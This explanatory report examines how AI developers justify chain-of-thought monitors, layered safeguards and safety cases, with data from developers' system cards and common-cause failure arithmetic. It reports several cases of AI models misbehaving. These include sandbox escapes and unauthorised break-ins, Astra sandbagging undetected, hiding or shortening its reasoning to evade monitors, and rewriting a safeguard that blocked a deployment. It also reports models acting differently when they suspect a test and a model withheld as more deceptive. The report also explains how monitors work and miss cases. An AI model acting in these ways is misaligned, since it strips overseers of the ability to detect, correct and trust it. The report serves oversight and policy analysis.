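# How developers justify untested safety techniques to regulators, boards and the public

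## What an untested safety technique is, and who must be persuaded

A safety technique is any method for preventing or limiting harm from a system. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring what it does, and containing it so that its actions cannot affect the outside world. The companies that build frontier models (AI models among the most generally capable of their time) release them with several of these techniques in place. They must then explain to regulators, their boards and the public why the techniques are good enough.

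Developers often have to justify a safety technique without the most important measurement, which is how well the whole technique performs in real use. A technique that lacks this measurement is untested, even if its parts have a long record. Component evidence is test results or experience with one part of a safety system taken alone. System-level evidence is test results or experience with the whole system in the conditions where people will use it. A technique can have plenty of component evidence and almost no system-level evidence. For example, a bench test of a smoke detector is component evidence, but it takes system-level evidence to show whether a particular building, with its own wiring and heavy sleepers, will empty in time.

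### A monitor that reads another model's reasoning

Modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer, mainly because doing so improves the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines a second use of this text, called the chain of thought, in which another model, the monitor, reads it and flags what looks wrong. Developers give this job to a model because there is so much to read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who analysed an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The researcher concluded that AI agents (models that act on their own with software tools) produce more activity than people can realistically watch without more AI.

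A working monitor has several stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that begins with small detectors, which inspect the watched model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). Suspicious cases go to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a breach of a critical boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even when everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between the first suspicion and the pause.

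Such a system usually uses a familiar language model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, used GPT-5 Thinking, which the company had already released, as the monitor in its tests. The researchers scored it by multiplying the share of real cases it flagged by the share of harmless cases it left alone, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. Monitorability here means how reliably a monitor can detect a model's errors or misconduct from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work, covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and concludes that most frontier reasoning models are "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". OpenAI calls monitorability "a two-sided property" because it depends on the monitored model as much as on the monitor.

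None of this shows what share of bad sessions a monitor would catch in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, for a respectable score of 0.81. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a million sessions contain 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Whether those 90 are then found depends on how many people or further models review the flagged sessions, and how quickly and carefully they do it. A staged design like OpenAI's leaves fewer sessions to review, but any stage that discards false alarms can also discard bad sessions.

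A developer in live operation can also count only the misconduct that its monitor caught, because the misconduct it missed is not logged. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, encountered this problem when it looked for past cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

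Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat monitoring as depending on five conditions. The written reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks; it must be readable; it must match the computation the model performed; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it; and reading it must add something to watching actions alone. A model can do well on readability and faithfulness and still get past the monitor, so they regard the detection rate as the most important measure. They don't examine whether the monitor covers all the relevant traffic, though they note that outside testers have found weaknesses in that coverage.

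### Five claims

A developer with an untested technique can still make a case for it, and the usual case comes down to five claims.

The novelty claim is that the method is new and better than what came before. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching actions and final outputs alone. This result is useful, but it only compares two methods, and a regulator needs to know whether the better one is effective enough.

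The known-parts claim is that the method uses only familiar components. People have used the language model inside the monitor for other work, and reviewing logs for signs of trouble is an old practice. Even careful writers can easily treat what is true of the parts as true of the whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended the passage on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The amendment clarified that the red team had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system.

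The layers claim is that other safeguards stand behind this one. Engineers call this principle defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a brief for Bloomberg Government, described the company's strategy as a "layered safety stack", and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, presents monitoring as an additional layer behind the model's own good conduct. How much protection each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail separately. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. The monitor is vulnerable to this because its evidence comes from the model it watches. Anthropic reported that the kind of biased reasoning that led one model into harmful acts would also have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors.

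The resemblance claim is that the technique, or the model it guards, is close to something already accepted. When OpenAI extended monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra, it wrote that the system "parallels our internal setup". Anthropic uses what it calls a continuity argument, which holds that because earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals over long use, a successor from a similar process probably has none either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. Regulators of some other products formally accept such reasoning as "approval by similarity", in which they permit a new product with less new testing because it resembles one already accepted.

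The correction claim is that the developer will watch the technique in use and fix what goes wrong. It usually comes with limited deployment, in which the developer releases a system to a few users and watches it closely to learn from it before a wider release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods did things that the company's evaluations had not captured, such as getting around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session, and replayed a small set of past cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious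 circumvention in the several weeks since. The correction claim holds only if someone notices the failure and can still undo it, and in this case the new monitor was itself one of the main ways to notice failures.

Developers who combine the novelty claim with the known-parts and resemblance claims call the same technique new when discussing its benefits and familiar when discussing its risks. These claims can still be consistent if the parts are old and combining them in a new way makes the method better. But the developer then needs evidence about the combination, which a record of the parts does not provide.

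### Why nobody may be able to test it fully beforehand

Some harms are too rare for testing alone to show that the risk is acceptable. As an illustration of what a developer might have to show, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If a system runs for n years without such an event, the highest yearly probability p that fits this record at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million years without such an event. No test programme can run that long, so part of the developer's case has to rest on argument.

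Models also change faster than the evidence about them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported no material loss of monitorability in two of its large training runs. Nine months later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without being detected. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, pairing a familiar monitor with a new model creates a new system, so the monitor's old catch rate does not carry over.

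Tests also differ from ordinary use. A model may act differently when it detects a test, and Anthropic concedes that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones". After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct that severe, and it called building representative tests an open research problem. OpenAI observed that better behaviour makes a monitor harder to test, because a model that seldom misbehaves gives the monitor little to catch. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists questions that need answers before anyone can have confidence in the method, including whether models write less candidly once they have learned that a monitor is reading.

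For these reasons, calling a technique untested does not by itself mean that its developer is at fault. The developer may have skipped a test it could have run, or the harm may be too rare to measure. In either case, it can state what it tested and how that differs from what it operates. Davies and Bearman recommend such disclosure for monitors, asking developers to report material differences between the monitor they evaluated and the one in production. The harder disagreement is about timing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* calls for measurement under deployment conditions before oversight regimes rely on monitoring. But the surest way to reproduce those conditions is to deploy, so someone has to decide how many people to expose to the risk to get the evidence.

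### What regulators, boards and the public can do and see

Safety engineers have a standard form for presenting such a decision to the people who must make it, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer writes the case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also stress that the argument must be defensible. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for years, though critics dispute how much assurance they give. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written at what is now the UK's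 AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues state that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

A regulator can demand evidence, restrict a product or fine its maker, where the law allows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists two laws that apply to the company's models: California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders and, in some cases, models in internal use. The United States has no equivalent national rule. Writing as OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Lehane (2026) called on Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to make national safety requirements mandatory, and promised to support state laws until it does. Regulators see what the law requires a company to file and what they think to ask for. For the monitor, that is more likely to be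 a summary of test scores than the daily alarms.

A board can delay or stop a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has the power, in effect, to halt a model's release. Directors are closer to the evidence than any outsider and may ask for whatever the company holds, but in practice they depend on what management brings them, and management commissioned the technique.

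Members of the public can refuse to use a product, sue over harm, or vote for people who will regulate it. Refusing to use a product does little for somebody whose records sit on a server that another person's AI agent breaks into. A lawsuit can force internal documents into the open, but usually only after the harm. Before then, the public has press reports and whatever developers choose to publish, chiefly system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic blacked out passages of its risk report that it thought would help misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but gave its technical staff the full version and promised it to some outside reviewers. Davies and Bearman compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported all five of the indicators they propose, although at least one company had reported each indicator. The reported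 figures come mostly from private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. An independent audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims, can narrow this information gap for regulators, boards and the public.

Disclosure alone does not settle the matter. OpenAI told the public that Astra had become harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

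Several kinds of evidence help show whether the five claims are credible. Developers' own documents show what companies assert and what they concede alongside those assertions. Probability and the theory of argument explain when results about parts can support a conclusion about the whole. The record of AI safeguards in use tests the layers and correction claims, and accident inquiries show how similar assurances turned out in older industries. For the resemblance claim, there are approval statistics from regulators who have accepted similarity as grounds for approval for decades. Reviews by regulators and auditors, along with boardroom records, show how much anyone in authority could check, and surveys measure what the public thinks of the assurances it hears.

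## What AI developers say in their own documents

When a company explains its safeguards in writing, outsiders can compare the text with later versions and with what the company tells other audiences. OpenAI's documents from 2026 suit this comparison because they describe the same few safeguards to engineers, customers, regulators and rival developers. Such documents are good evidence of what a developer claimed and when, but much weaker evidence that the claims were true, since the developer usually chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. They cannot show what anyone inside the company believed. Admissions generally deserve more weight than assurances because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, although a few admissions also make the assurances around them easier to accept.

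Many of these documents are promises about what a developer will do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, lists what developers' published policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards are ready, plans to test models at set times, and intentions to revise the policy itself. A regulator can use such a policy to hold a company to its commitments, but needs documents that report results, mainly system cards and risk reports, to learn whether a particular safeguard works.

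### Borrowing the safety case

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It wants developers to write a safety case before they start such training on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because, in its view, new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Readers can easily miss OpenAI's concession that it cannot yet match the rigour of these older industries, because the terms and form of argument it borrows from them carry their reputation.

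Under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it. Developers should also have partly trained models attack the sandboxes, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that can page staff and pause the training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, adds that several senior managers, each with a veto, should review every safety case. The managers who run the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

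Many of these practices are familiar from software security, where companies have long attacked their own defences and kept tamper-proof logs. OpenAI presents them as its current thinking and expects them to change. They apply only to training, not to employees' or customers' use of the finished model. The guidelines are a list of what OpenAI thinks a careful developer should do, so they cannot show how well the practices work together.

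OpenAI's later texts use the term "safety case" less cautiously. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes that give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". Within eight weeks, OpenAI went from describing a safety case as a distant ideal to describing it as a document that someone approves. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can require and approve a document that falls well short of aviation's standard, but the November texts do not mention the shortfall.

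In 2024, Anthropic published example safety arguments for future models, which it called "sketches". It said that a full safety case would contain far more detailed measurements, protocols and experimental designs, and could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably out of reach. Instead, it wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Outsiders can ask whether an approved safety case contains such a limit and what evidence supports it.

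### Layers that change places

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described three safeguards that reinforce one another. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) makes it less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach. By November the company counted four layers and wrote that if one fails, "others help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us".

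The November post gives more detail on how much OpenAI relies on each safeguard at different times. During research, the company does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it depends on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, restricts their privileges, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. Agents that employees or customers use for practical work need more access, so OpenAI has to loosen containment and rely more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

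The number of layers can therefore overstate how well protected a model is. A safeguard that provides most of the protection during training may provide much less after release, when far more people are exposed to a failure. OpenAI does address this, writing that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. Only evidence about the system as a whole can support the claim that they are sufficient.

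OpenAI has offered more limited evidence for its monitor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a 29 October post in which the company explained the monitor stage by stage. A monitor does not log what it misses, but OpenAI can estimate this because it sends a random 5% of the activity that its small detectors have cleared to the next stage anyway. If the later reviewers found three problems in that sample, about 60 had probably slipped past the detectors in all. The estimate leaves out any problems that the reviewers also overlook. Frontier training runs and employees' coding sessions skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewers.

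OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through the improved monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay tested a whole chain of detectors and reviewers on a real incident. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitor after studying that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new attack. The replay also cannot show what staff would have done with the alert.

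Control Room acts after an alert, cutting off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. OpenAI justifies it mainly by its design. The company argues that a switch works better on the few central paths that all research use of models passes through than in researchers' own code, which varies and changes often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many false alarms have triggered it. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or the monitor has decided to stop the job. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in a September incident, OpenAI took two and a half hours to end a run although the alert came promptly, partly because staff were unsure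 whether to stop it.

### Better aligned and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the company's most detailed published argument for releasing a model with a weakened safeguard. Its central claim is that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though monitoring Astra's reasoning reveals less.

In one test, OpenAI placed the models in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. It made the instructions ambiguous, the files easy to confuse and the permissions complicated, but gave every task a safe route to completion. It then counted how often a model did something it should not have done, such as making an unauthorized purchase or leaking data. The company ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.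 Users get the policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
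| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most striking drop is from 18.8% to 3.4%, or about 82%. In the setup that users receive, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, which is still a large improvement of about 63%. These rates don't measure how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

The confirmation policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, but it cut Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The same proportional cut would have brought Astra's rate down to about 1.4%. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the training and the written policy probably prevent many of the same mistakes. A developer who measured each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would have expected about half the failures that OpenAI found.

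A second piece of evidence comes from 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had each model produce a new final turn while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, and neither received one at level 4. A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to deploy an unreviewed change, and Astra rewrote the safeguard blocking the deployment.

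This result is harder to interpret than the workplace test because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information. A model that behaved no better but wrote less about its reasons could also be flagged less often. The simulation therefore cannot fully offset the loss of monitorability, because it too relies on the chain of thought.

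OpenAI has other evidence that is less affected by this problem. In one test, a second model blocked a risky command and told the first model not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases and Astra in none. In another test, the model received a warning or was denied permission, and the share of cases in which it looked for a workaround fell from 64% to 19%. OpenAI also planted honeypots, which are tempting but forbidden targets, beside very hard cybersecurity exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. These tests measure what the models tried to do, so quieter reasoning is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

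Astra may still have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. In the Codex simulation, its reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every case in which either model voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This check could not exclude cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down. The system card also includes a warning from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Astra's low rates of misconduct in Apollo's short tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

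OpenAI compared monitorability across three kinds of monitor. One reads only the model's reasoning, another sees only its actions, and a third, the kind used in production, sees both. The company argues that many severe actions would be obvious without the reasoning. Deliberately poor safety research is harder to detect, because from the actions alone it can look like a lack of skill. Telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection by the monitor that reads only the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability", so the decline also affects the kind of monitor OpenAI uses in production.

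OpenAI is somewhat reassured that it found no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. This is less reassuring the more a model can do without writing, and that ability has grown. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. That was roughly ten times better than Sol. OpenAI said it had no plans to offer a mode without reasoning.

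OpenAI's argument for release rests on alignment, which it calls the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour in a large public release. It writes that "there is no substitute for this" and says that Astra's greater respect for restrictions made the company confident in releasing the model. Supporters can fairly argue that a better-behaved model with a weaker monitor may cause less harm than a worse-behaved model with a stronger one. Whether that holds for Astra depends on how far its good test results carry over to untested situations, where a monitor would also be most useful.

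### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Most of the alignment evidence for Astra compares it with Sol. This is practical because a developer can give both models the same tasks, and some flaws in a test will affect both. But a comparison doesn't establish how much risk remains.

The choice of test can also favour the newer model. OpenAI built one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals, by telling attacker models to defeat earlier GPT models. It acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are therefore "expected". If two equally safe models each fail on a different, random 10% of prompts, the first model will score zero and the second about 90% on a test built entirely from the first model's failures. OpenAI took half its prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This guards against rewarding a model that has only learned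 to resist the training attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

How a developer states a result also affects how reassuring it sounds. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page), up from 96.23% for Sol. On a separate set of attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. A chance of about one in twelve sounds less reassuring than 99.79% resistance, but the two results do not conflict, because the attacks differ. The first result also counts single attempts, while a determined attacker can keep trying.

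OpenAI's summary of the launch presents Astra's safeguards as partly new and partly familiar. It attributes Astra's greater robustness to "new robustness safety training techniques" and says the monitor for customers' use parallels the one already at work inside the company. The detailed section on prompt injection says the training continues and scales up an existing method, which is compatible with the summary. The results above are evidence that the trained model improved, but they don't show how the monitor performs among outside customers, whose work differs from that of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI makes a similar point about its Codex simulation, which it considers more useful for judging internal risk than external safety.

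Anthropic's continuity argument also compares a model with its predecessor, but Anthropic needed evidence that nothing important had changed, whereas OpenAI needed evidence that Astra was better than Sol. Anthropic gave its argument less weight because of a jump in capability. Such a jump can also weaken OpenAI's kind of argument if the more capable model is better at recognising tests.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also give a developer reason not to release it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to exceed its instructions. Giving up a finished product is costly, so this decision is stronger evidence of the company's intentions than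 a written commitment. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of careful pacing, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it on television as a normal part of business.

### One safeguard, several audiences

OpenAI gave customers, the general public, engineers and regulators each a different account of Astra's alignment and monitoring. Customers got the boldest one, on the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, which calls Astra the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. But the alignment section of the system card compares Astra's results with those of OpenAI's earlier models, which cannot show how Astra ranks against Anthropic's or Google's models.

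The public safety overview is more careful, and lists the loss of monitorability among the seven most important facts about the launch. It is still milder than the system card. OpenAI writes in the overview that monitorability "has decreased", but in the card it calls the decrease "substantial". In the overview, OpenAI also leaves out the workplace test's 18.8% and 3.4% figures, writing only that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned actions. It reports the Codex comparison as roughly half as many flags, without the card's sentence directing readers to the limits of the alignment tests, including the problem that models can recognise them.

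Researchers had received a stronger warning in 2025. That year, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. When it published the text in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, remained the foundation. The new document applies parts of those rules to specific legal duties. It uses the vocabulary of risk regulation, committing OpenAI to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" and not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds them. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

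OpenAI's framework treats a model's ability to evade monitoring as a sign that it belongs to a more dangerous class. The framework divides loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, into three tiers. A model in the second tier matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" by methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model has escaped human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

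OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to, and could sometimes evade its internal monitors. "Sometimes" falls short of the framework's "reliably", so the findings do not by themselves put Astra in the second tier. However, the framework also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The overview gives Astra's level for cybersecurity but no tier for loss of control, so the public cannot tell from it how OpenAI applied that caution to Astra.

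A regulator can learn from the framework what OpenAI will do if a risk is too high, but the framework leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. The system card contains far more measurements but does not state what result would have stopped the release. An outsider would need the measurements, the threshold and the documented reasoning to check the decision.

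The framework also states the correction claim unusually directly. For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may be a better safeguard than testing before it. This is partly reasonable, because an influence campaign involves many people and messages, which a test of a single model may not reproduce. But it means that the main evidence about this safeguard will arrive only after people have been exposed to the risk.

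By the end of November, OpenAI was also addressing its competitors. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports its proposal that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. In September, OpenAI had described monitoring as an additional layer behind alignment and had released Astra despite the decline. The company may have changed its mind, or it may hold that building the next generation requires a stricter standard than releasing the current one. Either way, critics can now judge OpenAI's next release by the standard it proposed in November.

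### Publishing an unfinished argument

Developers have a reasonable case for publishing before their arguments are complete. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it shared its training guidelines early to make its current thinking transparent and invite feedback. If companies waited until they could write a safety case as rigorous as an airliner's, outsiders might see no reasoning at all while the models went into use anyway. A published draft also gives other developers something to adopt. OpenAI has argued for common standards partly because its own pause in September was costly, and A News reports that OpenAI believes shared rules would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

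The Astra system card shows both the benefit and the drawback of this approach. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training and to add that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also renamed one of its measures of test-gaming and removed a chart that had caused confusion. The revisions made the document more accurate, and readers could see them in the change log. But the rollout had already begun, and anyone who had relied on the first version had done so without the added warnings.

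OpenAI warns that if later models lose monitorability as Astra did, it expects to have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It gave no numerical threshold for this warning, so outsiders have no agreed point at which to object.

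## When evidence about the parts supports a claim about the whole

OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are sufficient, but most of the measurements it publishes cover one safeguard at a time. Developers usually rely on reasoning to get from results about the parts to a conclusion about the whole system. Probability theory shows when that reasoning is valid, and safety engineers in older industries have methods for writing it down so that others can check it. Neither the theory nor these methods can prove that a particular AI system is safe, but both help outsiders see how much a developer had to assume to reach its conclusion from its test results.

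### What another layer is worth

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others, all three miss the same action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the claim behind defence in depth, and adds that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

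Whether evidence about individual techniques supports a claim about their combination depends heavily on whether the techniques fail independently, as Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If they always fail together, they will all fail in 10% of cases, ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

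Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Engineers often describe where a safeguard falls using the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its companion components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the measure to Fleming and says it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

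If beta is 0.2, a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause. Since each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions, 2% of all dangerous actions get past all three because of that common cause. In the remaining 98% of cases, each safeguard misses about 8% on its own. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³, or 2.05%, which is about twenty times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying the three miss rates. The table repeats the calculation for other values of beta, with each safeguard still missing 10%.

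| Beta factor | Three safeguards all miss | Four safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 0.3 | 3.03% | 3.00% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | 10% |

A fourth layer cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of ten if the safeguards are independent, but makes almost no difference if beta, the share of misses with a common cause, is 0.2. Halving beta from 0.2 nearly halves the joint miss rate. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for guarding generative AI, includes a general proof that extra layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below the rate of common-cause misses.

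A developer therefore needs to know beta, which is hard to estimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes one method for digital controls in nuclear plants. Analysts give the system a letter grade on each of eight factors, add up the corresponding points and divide by 51,000 to get beta. The result ranges from 0.001 for the best grades to 0.3 for the worst. In the three-safeguard example, the system would miss 0.11% of dangerous actions at the lowest beta and 3% at the highest. The method makes analysts explain their judgement but still depends on it, and a range chosen for nuclear controls may not suit AI.

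Data on single components do little to narrow the range. Engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). A developer can test each safeguard separately thousands of times and still not know which row of the table describes its system.

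The developer can claim, without knowing beta, that the whole stack misses no more than its best safeguard does, because an action must get past every safeguard to get past the stack. This holds as long as adding a safeguard doesn't weaken the others, such as by making staff less attentive. In the example, component evidence alone supports the claim that the joint miss rate is at most 10%. Any lower figure needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together.

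### Why separate safeguards miss the same cases

Two safeguards can fail together without sharing any parts. For example, two monitors from different companies might each miss 2% of the dangerous actions that are easy to spot and 82% of those that are well disguised. If nine out of ten dangerous actions are easy to spot and the rest are well disguised, each monitor misses 10% overall. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each group, 6.8% of all dangerous actions get past both monitors, rather than the 1% that multiplying their overall rates would suggest.

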